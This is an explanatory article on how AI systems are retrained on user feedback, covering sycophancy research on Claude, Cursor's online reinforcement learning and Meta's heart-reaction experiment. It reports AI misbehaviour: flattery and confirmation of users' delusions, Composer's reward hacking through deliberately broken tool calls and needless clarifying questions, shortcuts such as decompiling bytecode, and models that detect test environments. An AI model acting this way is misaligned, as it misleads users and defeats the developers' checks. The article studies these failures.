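# Training AI systems on user feedback: how it goes wrong, and what it does to trust and adoption

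## How AI systems learn from the people who use them

Developers keep changing chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems after release, partly in response to how people use them. When a user clicks a thumbs-up, accepts a suggested line of code or comes back the next day, the developer records it and uses such records to evaluate the system or train its next version. These signals are called user feedback. User feedback is plentiful and inexpensive to collect, and it comes from the people the system is meant to serve.

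User ratings measure approval, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. A system trained to please its users can therefore become one they should not trust, where trust means being willing to depend on a system whose behaviour one cannot fully check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, lead them to adopt the assistant's value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant.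 Still, it is consistent with OpenAI's experience in April 2025, when the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much and that users in trials had liked.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model contains a good deal of knowledge but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on new varieties of plants, much as a scraped web page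 might. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather good responses to a wide range of prompts, some written by people and some by existing models, and train the model to reproduce them token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. But somebody has to produce each good answer first, and, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

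Reinforcement learning uses that asymmetry. It trains a model by making highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the kind that rated well. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reward is the number that training is designed to maximize.

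Where does the number come from? For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer. No program can check a letter of condolence. So developers train a second model, the reward model (or preference model), on human judgements, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The usual data are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

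$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

fits the choices people made as well as it can. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will ever read. That is the whole attraction, but it also means that the policy is now chasing a prediction of human approval, errors included.

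User feedback is usually one of several rewards used in training. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and notes that the relative weights of these rewards shape the resulting model. Post-training, which covers all training after pre-training, now also relies on text generated by other models, though Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5 included data from users' feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users had permitted for training. This description is too broad to show that users' thumbs-up ratings serve as a reward.

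### Annotators and users

For most of this method's short history, paid annotators rather than users have judged the model's answers. Annotators are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparison data at around $500,000, delivered weekly over about six weeks, with a fair share of the early batches wasted. Annotators also work from long written instructions, which gives the developer some control over what counts as a good answer.

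*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, identifies a weakness in relying on annotators who follow guidelines: they may not share the goals and values of the users they stand in for. The concern is reasonable, since an annotator judging a dinner recipe doesn't know what is in the user's fridge. User feedback is also free, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) lists two further attractions for developers: satisfied users use the product more, and feedback from individuals lets a model adapt to each of them.

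But users, unlike annotators, have a stake in the answer. A person who asks whether their business plan is sound would like to hear that it is. Their feedback can therefore encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses, as is almost always the case with user feedback.

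Users also often rate a response within seconds, although the consequences of advice may take months to show. And they see only part of what the system did. Williams and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that tries to reserve a table and fails. The model receives the error message, but the user sees only what the assistant reports, so a cheerful false confirmation may well earn a thumbs-up. Paid annotators can miss hidden steps just as easily, so using them instead of users does not solve this problem.

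The biggest difference between annotators and users is memory. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so its ways of winning approval have to work on annotators on average. With a returning user, the model may have a history in memory and can fit its answer to that person. The difference is smaller when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they type reveals something about them.

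### Clicks, edits and complaints

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is one the developer infers from the user's behaviour. Both need interpreting, as the last column suggests.

| Signal | Kind | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | A click under a ChatGPT answer | The news was welcome, whether or not it was true |
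| Emoji reaction | Explicit | A heart on a Meta AI message | A friendly goodbye |
| Side-by-side vote | Explicit | Picking one of two ChatGPT answers | The answers were nearly identical |
| Accepted suggestion | Implicit | Pressing Tab in a code editor | The user deleted it a minute later |
| Follow-up message | Implicit | A complaint or a correction | The user changed their mind |
| Asking again, or leaving | Implicit | Regenerating an answer, closing the tab | Curiosity, or a question fully answered |
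| Return visit | Implicit | Opening the chatbot the next day | Habit |

Explicit signals are scarce. In Han and colleagues' data from Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart. Those hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to close a conversation warmly. A model trained on them learns mostly from a small and unusual slice of its use. (The paper files the heart under implicit signals, although a user has to press and hold a message to give one.)

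Implicit signals are far more plentiful. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts the programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. The feature shows a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough, but it still produces a vast record of which suggestions people accepted or ignored.

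In ordinary chat, the richest implicit signal is what the user types next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The reply shows what was wrong and how to fix it, without the user having to click anything. Collecting such replies also avoids interrupting users to ask for ratings, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi looked for them in two large collections of chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Training on what the replies said, and not just on whether they were positive or negative, helped with short, human-designed test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

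### The cycle

These pieces form a loop. The system answers, users react, and the developer turns the reactions into a reward and trains the model on it. Users then react to the updated model, which gives the developer the next round of feedback.

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' sessions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions before release. Cursor works this quickly partly to keep the data on-policy, meaning that the version being updated is the one that produced the data. The engineers say they train on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. OpenAI moved more slowly, making five major updates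 to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT.

User feedback can steer a system without entering its training data. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side votes and patterns of use. If the version users like better tends to be released, release decisions favor the same behavior that a reward based on user feedback would, but in larger steps and with people able to object.

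The old model has also influenced the users who rate the new one. Months with an agreeable assistant may change what people ask, what tone they expect and which answers they rate highly, and people who disliked it may have left and stopped giving ratings. These possible effects make it hard to tell why feedback changes over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowering potential became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in who gave feedback, or in how much those people trusted AI.

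Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product to show someone next, learned from user feedback before chatbots did. Williams and colleagues note that retraining on live user reactions is standard practice for these systems, and that the incentive to maximise user satisfaction is much the same as for chatbots. But a recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever is likely to please the person reading it.

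### Weights, memory and conversation

Retraining is one of several reasons an assistant may start to behave differently. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, so it affects everyone who uses that version. Many assistants also have a stored memory, a set of notes about one user that the software gives the model in later conversations with that user only. Each reply also depends on everything written so far in the current conversation. Without stored memory, that influence ends when the conversation does.

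A model's behavior can change a lot within a conversation, even though its weights stay the same. Lambert recounts an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a simulated user in distress grew steadily more attached to the assistant. At the sixteenth turn, the user asked whether it could be just the two of them forever, and the model replied that it wanted that too. The evidence on stored memory is more limited. OpenAI has seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence that it does so broadly.

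Drift occurs when a system's behaviour gradually departs from what its developer intended, whether over a single conversation or a year of updates. Recognising it requires some record of what the developer intended. Lambert values published specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec because they let outsiders compare what a model does with what its designers wanted. The causes of drift can also combine. Retraining may alter the weights in a way that changes how the model uses what its memory holds about a user, so that a fault in the shared model shows up only in some people's chats.

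### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A call centre wants to solve its customers' problems. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager tracks average call length, reasonably assuming that competent staff finish sooner. When the manager ties bonuses to short calls, staff begin to hang up on difficult customers. Call length was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, and it worked until staff were rewarded for keeping calls short.

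The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, which Lambert also gives, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, the reward and the real quality of the answers typically rise together at first, but later the reward keeps climbing while quality levels off and falls. This happens because the reward was a slightly inaccurate measure of quality from the start, and hard optimisation exploits the inaccuracy. It differs from memorising training examples because the model is still getting better at what the reward measures.

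According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions that are easy to accept but save little work. It added other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, producing long completions padded with comments, and the engineers had to add a penalty for those.

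Chatbots have no signal equivalent to whether a user keeps suggested code in a file. Han and colleagues call the heart reaction a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They justify choosing it by its link to retention. Among users of Meta's chatbot, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is reasonable evidence that hearts predict who comes back, but coming back is also a proxy, and people return to assistants that flatter them as well as to ones that help them.

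## What users reward when they rate an answer

A rating shows that a user liked or disliked an answer, but not why. To learn what kinds of conversations tend to get a thumbs-up, researchers have to sort many rated conversations by something other than the rating. Sharma and colleagues did this for conversations with Claude, using language models to sort them by the risk that each would leave the user less able to judge or act for themselves.

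### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

The researchers use "disempowerment" for distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is just degraded scrubland. It might nudge her into ranking jobs above conservation when she would not do so on her own. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and let the assistant write her public comment, which then misstates her view.

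A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. A doctor has this potential over a patient because the doctor explains the illness and controls the prescription, whether or not the doctor ever misuses that power. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

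| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | How often (moderate; severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms a delusion or makes things up | About 1 in 245; 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | About 1 in 210; 1 in 2,100 |
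| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life | About 1 in 113; 1 in 6,000 |

The moderate category is broad enough to include a job applicant who asks the assistant whether to apply, what to put in the cover letter, what to wear and when to follow up, which many people would call ordinary help. Moderate action distortion was about fifty times as common as severe, so a finding about "moderate or severe" conversations is mostly about moderate ones. Oddly, the rules also count a student who hands in an AI-written ethics paper as a mild case, because the topic involves the student's values, but don't count one who hands in an AI-written science paper.

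The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. Finally, a model grouped and summarised the results, so nobody needed to read a user's conversation.

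To check the grading, a person labelled 50 conversations by hand. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is decent agreement on a fuzzy concept, but 50 conversations are too few to measure errors on very rare events. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300 would produce as many severe reality distortions as the study found, and a sample this small cannot rule that out. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The frequencies are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, if the measured rate held, an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

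The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if many conversations were misclassified. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle in the paper (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's summary), but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Sycophancy followed a similar pattern in separate research by Anthropic, which found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

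Reality distortion most often came from Claude agreeing with users, and rarely from outright invention. A user would bring a suspicion about a colleague or a theory about their own spiritual importance, Claude would endorse it in words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would return with a larger version. Users also asked for moral verdicts and ready-made messages ("am I wrong?", "what should I do?") and seldom argued with what they got. Claude was mostly giving people what they had asked for in these conversations, so their approval is less surprising.

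### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues analyzed ratings from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, which users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average approval for all three kinds of distortion. Given the high overall approval, this advantage cannot be more than about twenty percentage points. But it appeared across all the topics the researchers examined, so it is not simply due to people rating personal conversations more kindly.

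Timing could explain some of this. The share of thumbs-up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over roughly the same period. Pooling the months therefore means that the flagged conversations come disproportionately from later months, when users rated more generously. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and the study treats each rating as applying to the whole conversation up to that point. The authors' more modest inference seems safe: the ratings don't show the dislike they ought to show if people noticed this behaviour and objected to it.

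The researchers also looked for conversations in which the user seemed to have acted on what they were told, either by adopting a false belief (actualised reality distortion) or by doing something out of keeping with their values (actualised action distortion). They call both actualised disempowerment. In the December sample, they found signs of the first in 0.048% of conversations and of the second in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

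In the rated set, conversations with signs of actualised action distortion scored well below the baseline, as did those with signs of actualised value judgement distortion. These low ratings are weak evidence that people like such advice until they try it, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who sent the drafted message and was happy with the outcome would not have counted. The evidence for value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers found no actualised cases in the December sample and had no confirmed examples on which to check that classifier.

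In cases of reality distortion, by contrast, people who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, still rated their conversations above the baseline, and most showed no regret. This is the more troubling result for anyone who trains on ratings, because users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to report it.

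### Testing a preference model

Developers seldom train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model of the sort used to train Claude. This model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew one from a model told to validate and direct the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which replies supported the distortion.

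The test was to keep whichever reply the preference model scored highest from a growing number of candidates, which imitates training harder to raise that model's scores. As the number of candidates grew, the share of disempowering replies among those kept would rise if the preference model favoured them and fall if it disfavoured them. The share changed little. So this preference model lacked the bias towards disempowering replies that the thumbs data suggest, but it didn't reliably protect against them either.

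One published example shows how hard it can be to judge which reply is better. A user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to just decide for them. Both replies recommend eating first, then returning to the report. The reply that issues orders scored 0.838, and the one that gives the same advice but leaves the decision to the user scored −0.139. If these scores follow the formula in the previous section, the preference model gives the bossy reply about a 73% chance of being preferred. Many people would agree with that preference, since the user had asked for a decision. The grading was also noisy, with Opus sometimes giving different verdicts to replies that had no apparent difference between them.

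Concern about this tendency in human judgements predates the Claude data. Sharma and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper with the same first author, to support the claim that human feedback can encourage models to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. They add that most preference data record what people want in the short term. This applies to paid annotators as well as users, and would explain why a preference model trained for honesty can still favour a reply that makes the user's decision for them.

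### Who gives the ratings

Very few conversations receive a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 randomly chosen developers who used it regularly. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most a third of the developers rated anything. Ratings are probably rare because people at work don't want to stop and click.

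Nam and colleagues looked instead at the tone of the developer's next message. A language model scored each message from extremely negative to extremely positive. Because the model kept labeling pasted error logs as angry, a separate step first picked out the person's own words. About 8% of turns expressed some feeling, more than thirteen times as many as had a rating. Human readers agreed with the model's label in 75% of a sample. Where a turn had both a rating and a clear tone, the two tended to match, but there were only 32 such turns.

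There were about seven complaints for every compliment, whereas Claude's users gave four thumbs up for every thumbs down. The products and their users differ, so the comparison is loose, but a plausible reason for the gap is that programmers have to report code that doesn't work to get it fixed, and don't have to say thank you when it does. An AI developer could therefore get quite a different picture of the same assistant depending on which signal it trains on. Neither signal measures correctness. As the Google researchers point out, a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

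Little is known about the people who do click. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people in May 2023, aiming for ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were under 35 and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and partly through a paid survey site, so these figures may reflect the recruiting as much as who rates. Their main argument is that the interface invites quick, frequent, individual verdicts on how well an answer performed, and gives users no way to discuss with one another, or with the company, what the system should be for. A user who thought ChatGPT should not give a certain kind of advice could say so in the comment box that opened after a thumbs-down, but the comment was tied to a single answer and went only to the company.

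The mix of raters can also shift as the product improves. Sharma and colleagues suggest that when a model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people send feedback about them, and emotional or personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. Software development's share of Claude's rated conversations did decline over the period. A developer who kept the same training recipe would then train the model increasingly on the topics where approval is least reliable.

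### Feedback in chat logs

Because ratings are scarce, several groups have looked for feedback in the conversation itself. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that in long exchanges more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted over 170,000 examples of feedback from chats and reported that training on them helped.

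Interpreting feedback correctly is harder than finding it. "Could you label the y-axis?" might be a complaint about a missing label or simply the next request. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort messages from their fully labelled conversations into praise, complaint or neither. Its accuracy was 30% with the earlier study's instructions and 55% with Liu and colleagues' own. Even at 55%, a large part of the training signal comes from misread messages, apart from any mistakes the users themselves make.

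Users are not always right. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on the chat collection WildChat, identifies a safety problem this can cause. When a model correctly declines a sensitive request, the user may respond with irritation, and a naive system would learn from this that refusing was a mistake. The project therefore checks whether a refusal was justified before counting the complaint. Such cases may be rare. In the logs that Liu and colleagues examined, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints, and they conclude that most complaints follow answers that were simply unsatisfactory. But a small number of misleading complaints can still matter if they all weaken the same safeguard.

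The requests that led users to praise the model were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing when it should have.

Liu and colleagues trained models by encouraging responses that users had praised and discouraging those that had drawn complaints. This kind of feedback helped one model and set another back. Vicuna-7B, a small open model trained on one set of logs, stayed at 6.09 on a benchmark of easier questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Mistral-7B, trained on feedback from WildChat, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on the easier benchmark and from −19.0 to 11.7 on the harder one. Mistral had started with much lower scores, so almost any sensible signal might have helped it. Both models are small and now old, so the results are a poor guide to what a large developer could achieve with better filtering.

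### Public voting sites

The logs that did not improve Vicuna came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to rank the models, and developers want theirs to rank high. But visitors come more to test models than to get something done. Liu and colleagues describe the site's conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks.

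Praise meant different things on the two services. Researchers compared the requests that had drawn praise on each, using an existing scale of prompt quality that rewards such things as being specific and posing a real problem. In WildChat, where people mostly used the model for everyday tasks, those requests scored highest, and the praise may well have been for good answers to hard questions. In the Arena logs they scored lowest, and many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user praised the model to coax it further. A system that counted compliments would have recorded a "great job" used this way as real approval.

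These were written comments from 2023, not votes, so they don't show how much jailbreakers influenced the rankings. A more general problem is that voters usually have no stake in the answer. Someone who will never cook the recipe or run the code can judge only how it reads. A voter with no stake in a business plan has no wish to hear that it is good, but also won't find out if it fails. A high ranking is therefore stronger evidence that a model impresses people who like testing models than that it serves people who depend on it.

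### When users notice errors and flattery

Ratings are still useful, because users run into faults that no test set contains and report many of them. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers in ChatGPT with other labelled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the users' reports, but feedback did help make the model more truthful. This fits the pattern in the chat logs, where complaints are most informative when users can see for themselves that something is wrong.

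Some users can recognise flattery too. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users had devised their own tests. One, who was relying on ChatGPT for a start-up, gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it approved of them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or asked it twice with opposite slants to see whether the answer followed the slant. Many recognised the opening compliment and found it tiresome.

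Many others liked being agreed with. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 10% expressed positive ones. Some of those who valued it were dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and a contributor who worked in mental health defended the model's affirming style as healing. The researchers counted emotional words in posts they had found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the estimates cover people who were already talking about the subject. They don't show what share of all users would notice flattery in an answer they were about to rate. They do suggest that a developer who removed all warmth would also get complaints, some of them fair.

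Even users who notice flattery may not report it. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable, which change the assistant only for the person who writes them. One user had learned to skip past the compliments. Another had moved to Grok, a rival chatbot, after Grok told them that an offensive joke was rude. Neither user's response gives a flattering answer a thumbs-down, and someone who has switched to a competitor will not be rating ChatGPT's next version.

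## How a deployed model is retrained on its users' behaviour

The code editor Cursor retrains its code-completion model, Tab, on whether users accept its suggestions, so they give feedback without stopping to rate anything. Tab runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and may then propose an edit. The user accepts the edit by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by carrying on with something else. Cursor collects enough of these responses to retrain the model several times a day.

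### When Tab should stay silent

A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so it is best to suggest nothing when even a perfect model could not know what the programmer is about to do. One solution is a separate filter, and Jackson and colleagues describe one that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 pieces of information, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing, so its engineers built that choice into the reward.

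In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

which is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so showing it beats silence. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The threshold is Cursor's judgement about how much interruption a good suggestion is worth, since one acceptance pays for three rejections. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would move it to 40%.

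Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. Size matters because a system optimised only for acceptance can end up offering trivial completions, as GitHub found with Copilot.

### Policy gradients and fresh data

Tab learns from these rewards by a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, so in similar situations it will sometimes suggest different edits or none. Training compares the rewards for these choices and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The randomness is essential because users can only accept or reject suggestions they see.

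The method works out which small change to the weights would raise the current version's average reward, so it needs records of what that version does. Suppose yesterday's model mostly proposed closing brackets and today's mostly proposes whole functions. Yesterday's records contain thousands of reactions to brackets and few to functions, so they are a poor guide to improving today's model. Because every update makes the existing records stale, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people react to get fresh on-policy data. For Tab, each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

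The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is the improvement the reward was designed to produce. The figures do not show whether the accepted code was any better.

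### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a model that carries out whole tasks in steps. It uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands, and can look at the results before deciding what to do next. Most of its training takes place in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes practice tasks in close imitations of real sessions, with a reward that depends on whether the code is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. Further rewards and penalties discourage irritating habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

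In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a further stage of training, a five-hour cycle of retraining on users' sessions. Each update needs a large batch of sessions because a single user's reaction is a noisy sign of whether the agent did well. Before release, each new version has to pass tests that include CursorBench, a collection of tasks taken from the company's own engineers' sessions.

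In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains, and the engineers published no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses, rather than better code, may also explain some of the fall in complaints.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

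The engineers also report two cases of reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In each case, Composer found a response that carried no penalty and that it could give whenever a real attempt would probably lose points, just as Tab could avoid a penalty by making no suggestion.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. If a call is broken, the tool can't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls from the training data, so an attempt containing one could never count against the model. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt would usually bring a negative reward, while a broken call would bring no penalty. Training therefore discouraged genuine attempts that failed but not broken calls, and Composer began making broken calls on hard tasks. The engineers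 call this deliberate, although the incentive is enough to explain it without the model planning it. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

The second problem was harder to spot because Composer should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing points on a risky edit by asking a question instead. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

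A reward of zero for showing no suggestion suits Tab, because the programmer carries on typing. The same reward would suit an agent's questions less well, because an unnecessary question leaves the programmer waiting for the work they handed over.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training uses live traffic, since a model can exploit every part of the system from data collection to the reward formula, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, and their objections serve as bug reports.

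The argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, as the engineers themselves say. If it does, raising it must make the model better. That is true by definition, but both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The needless questions presumably annoyed many people, but as far as the engineers' account goes, the problem was found by someone tracking how often the agent edited code, not by users.

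Users also can't object to faults they don't notice. They will notice an agent that won't write code, but they can easily miss a security hole or a test that the agent has weakened until it passes. Such code may stay in a project for months, and if its survival counts as a sign of quality, the model is rewarded for the fault. A model may even learn to hide its failures, as experiments with simulated users have found.

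Simulated training also has better safeguards against shortcuts than the argument suggests. In one kind of practice task described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. During training on artificial tasks like these, the model found a leftover Python cache and worked out its format to recover part of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both. User complaints would have been a poor way to find them, because the code worked and a user might well have been happy with it.

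One clear advantage of live training is that a real session contains no fake environment for the model to recognise. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Realism is therefore a stronger argument for training on real use than catching cheating is. Users will reveal faults that get in their way, but only after putting up with them, and somebody still has to look for the rest.

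### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Chat products usually have no code to check, but developers can train on users' approval instead. In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues did this with heart reactions and varied how much the hearts counted. They first trained a reward model on a million examples from the company's chatbot to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose the examples so that a tenth had one, since a more natural sample would have contained almost none. During training, the chat model wrote four replies to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the chat model learned from that choice. Separate reward models, based on annotators' judgements, steered the chat model towards helpfulness and safety.

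The researchers then compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
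| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, so nearly all messages still got no reaction. The smaller increase is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages as independent, though one person may send dozens.

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's manner. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and people gave it more hearts, especially in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give one as they leave. The version with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several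 times in a row, it answered each message with another goodbye.

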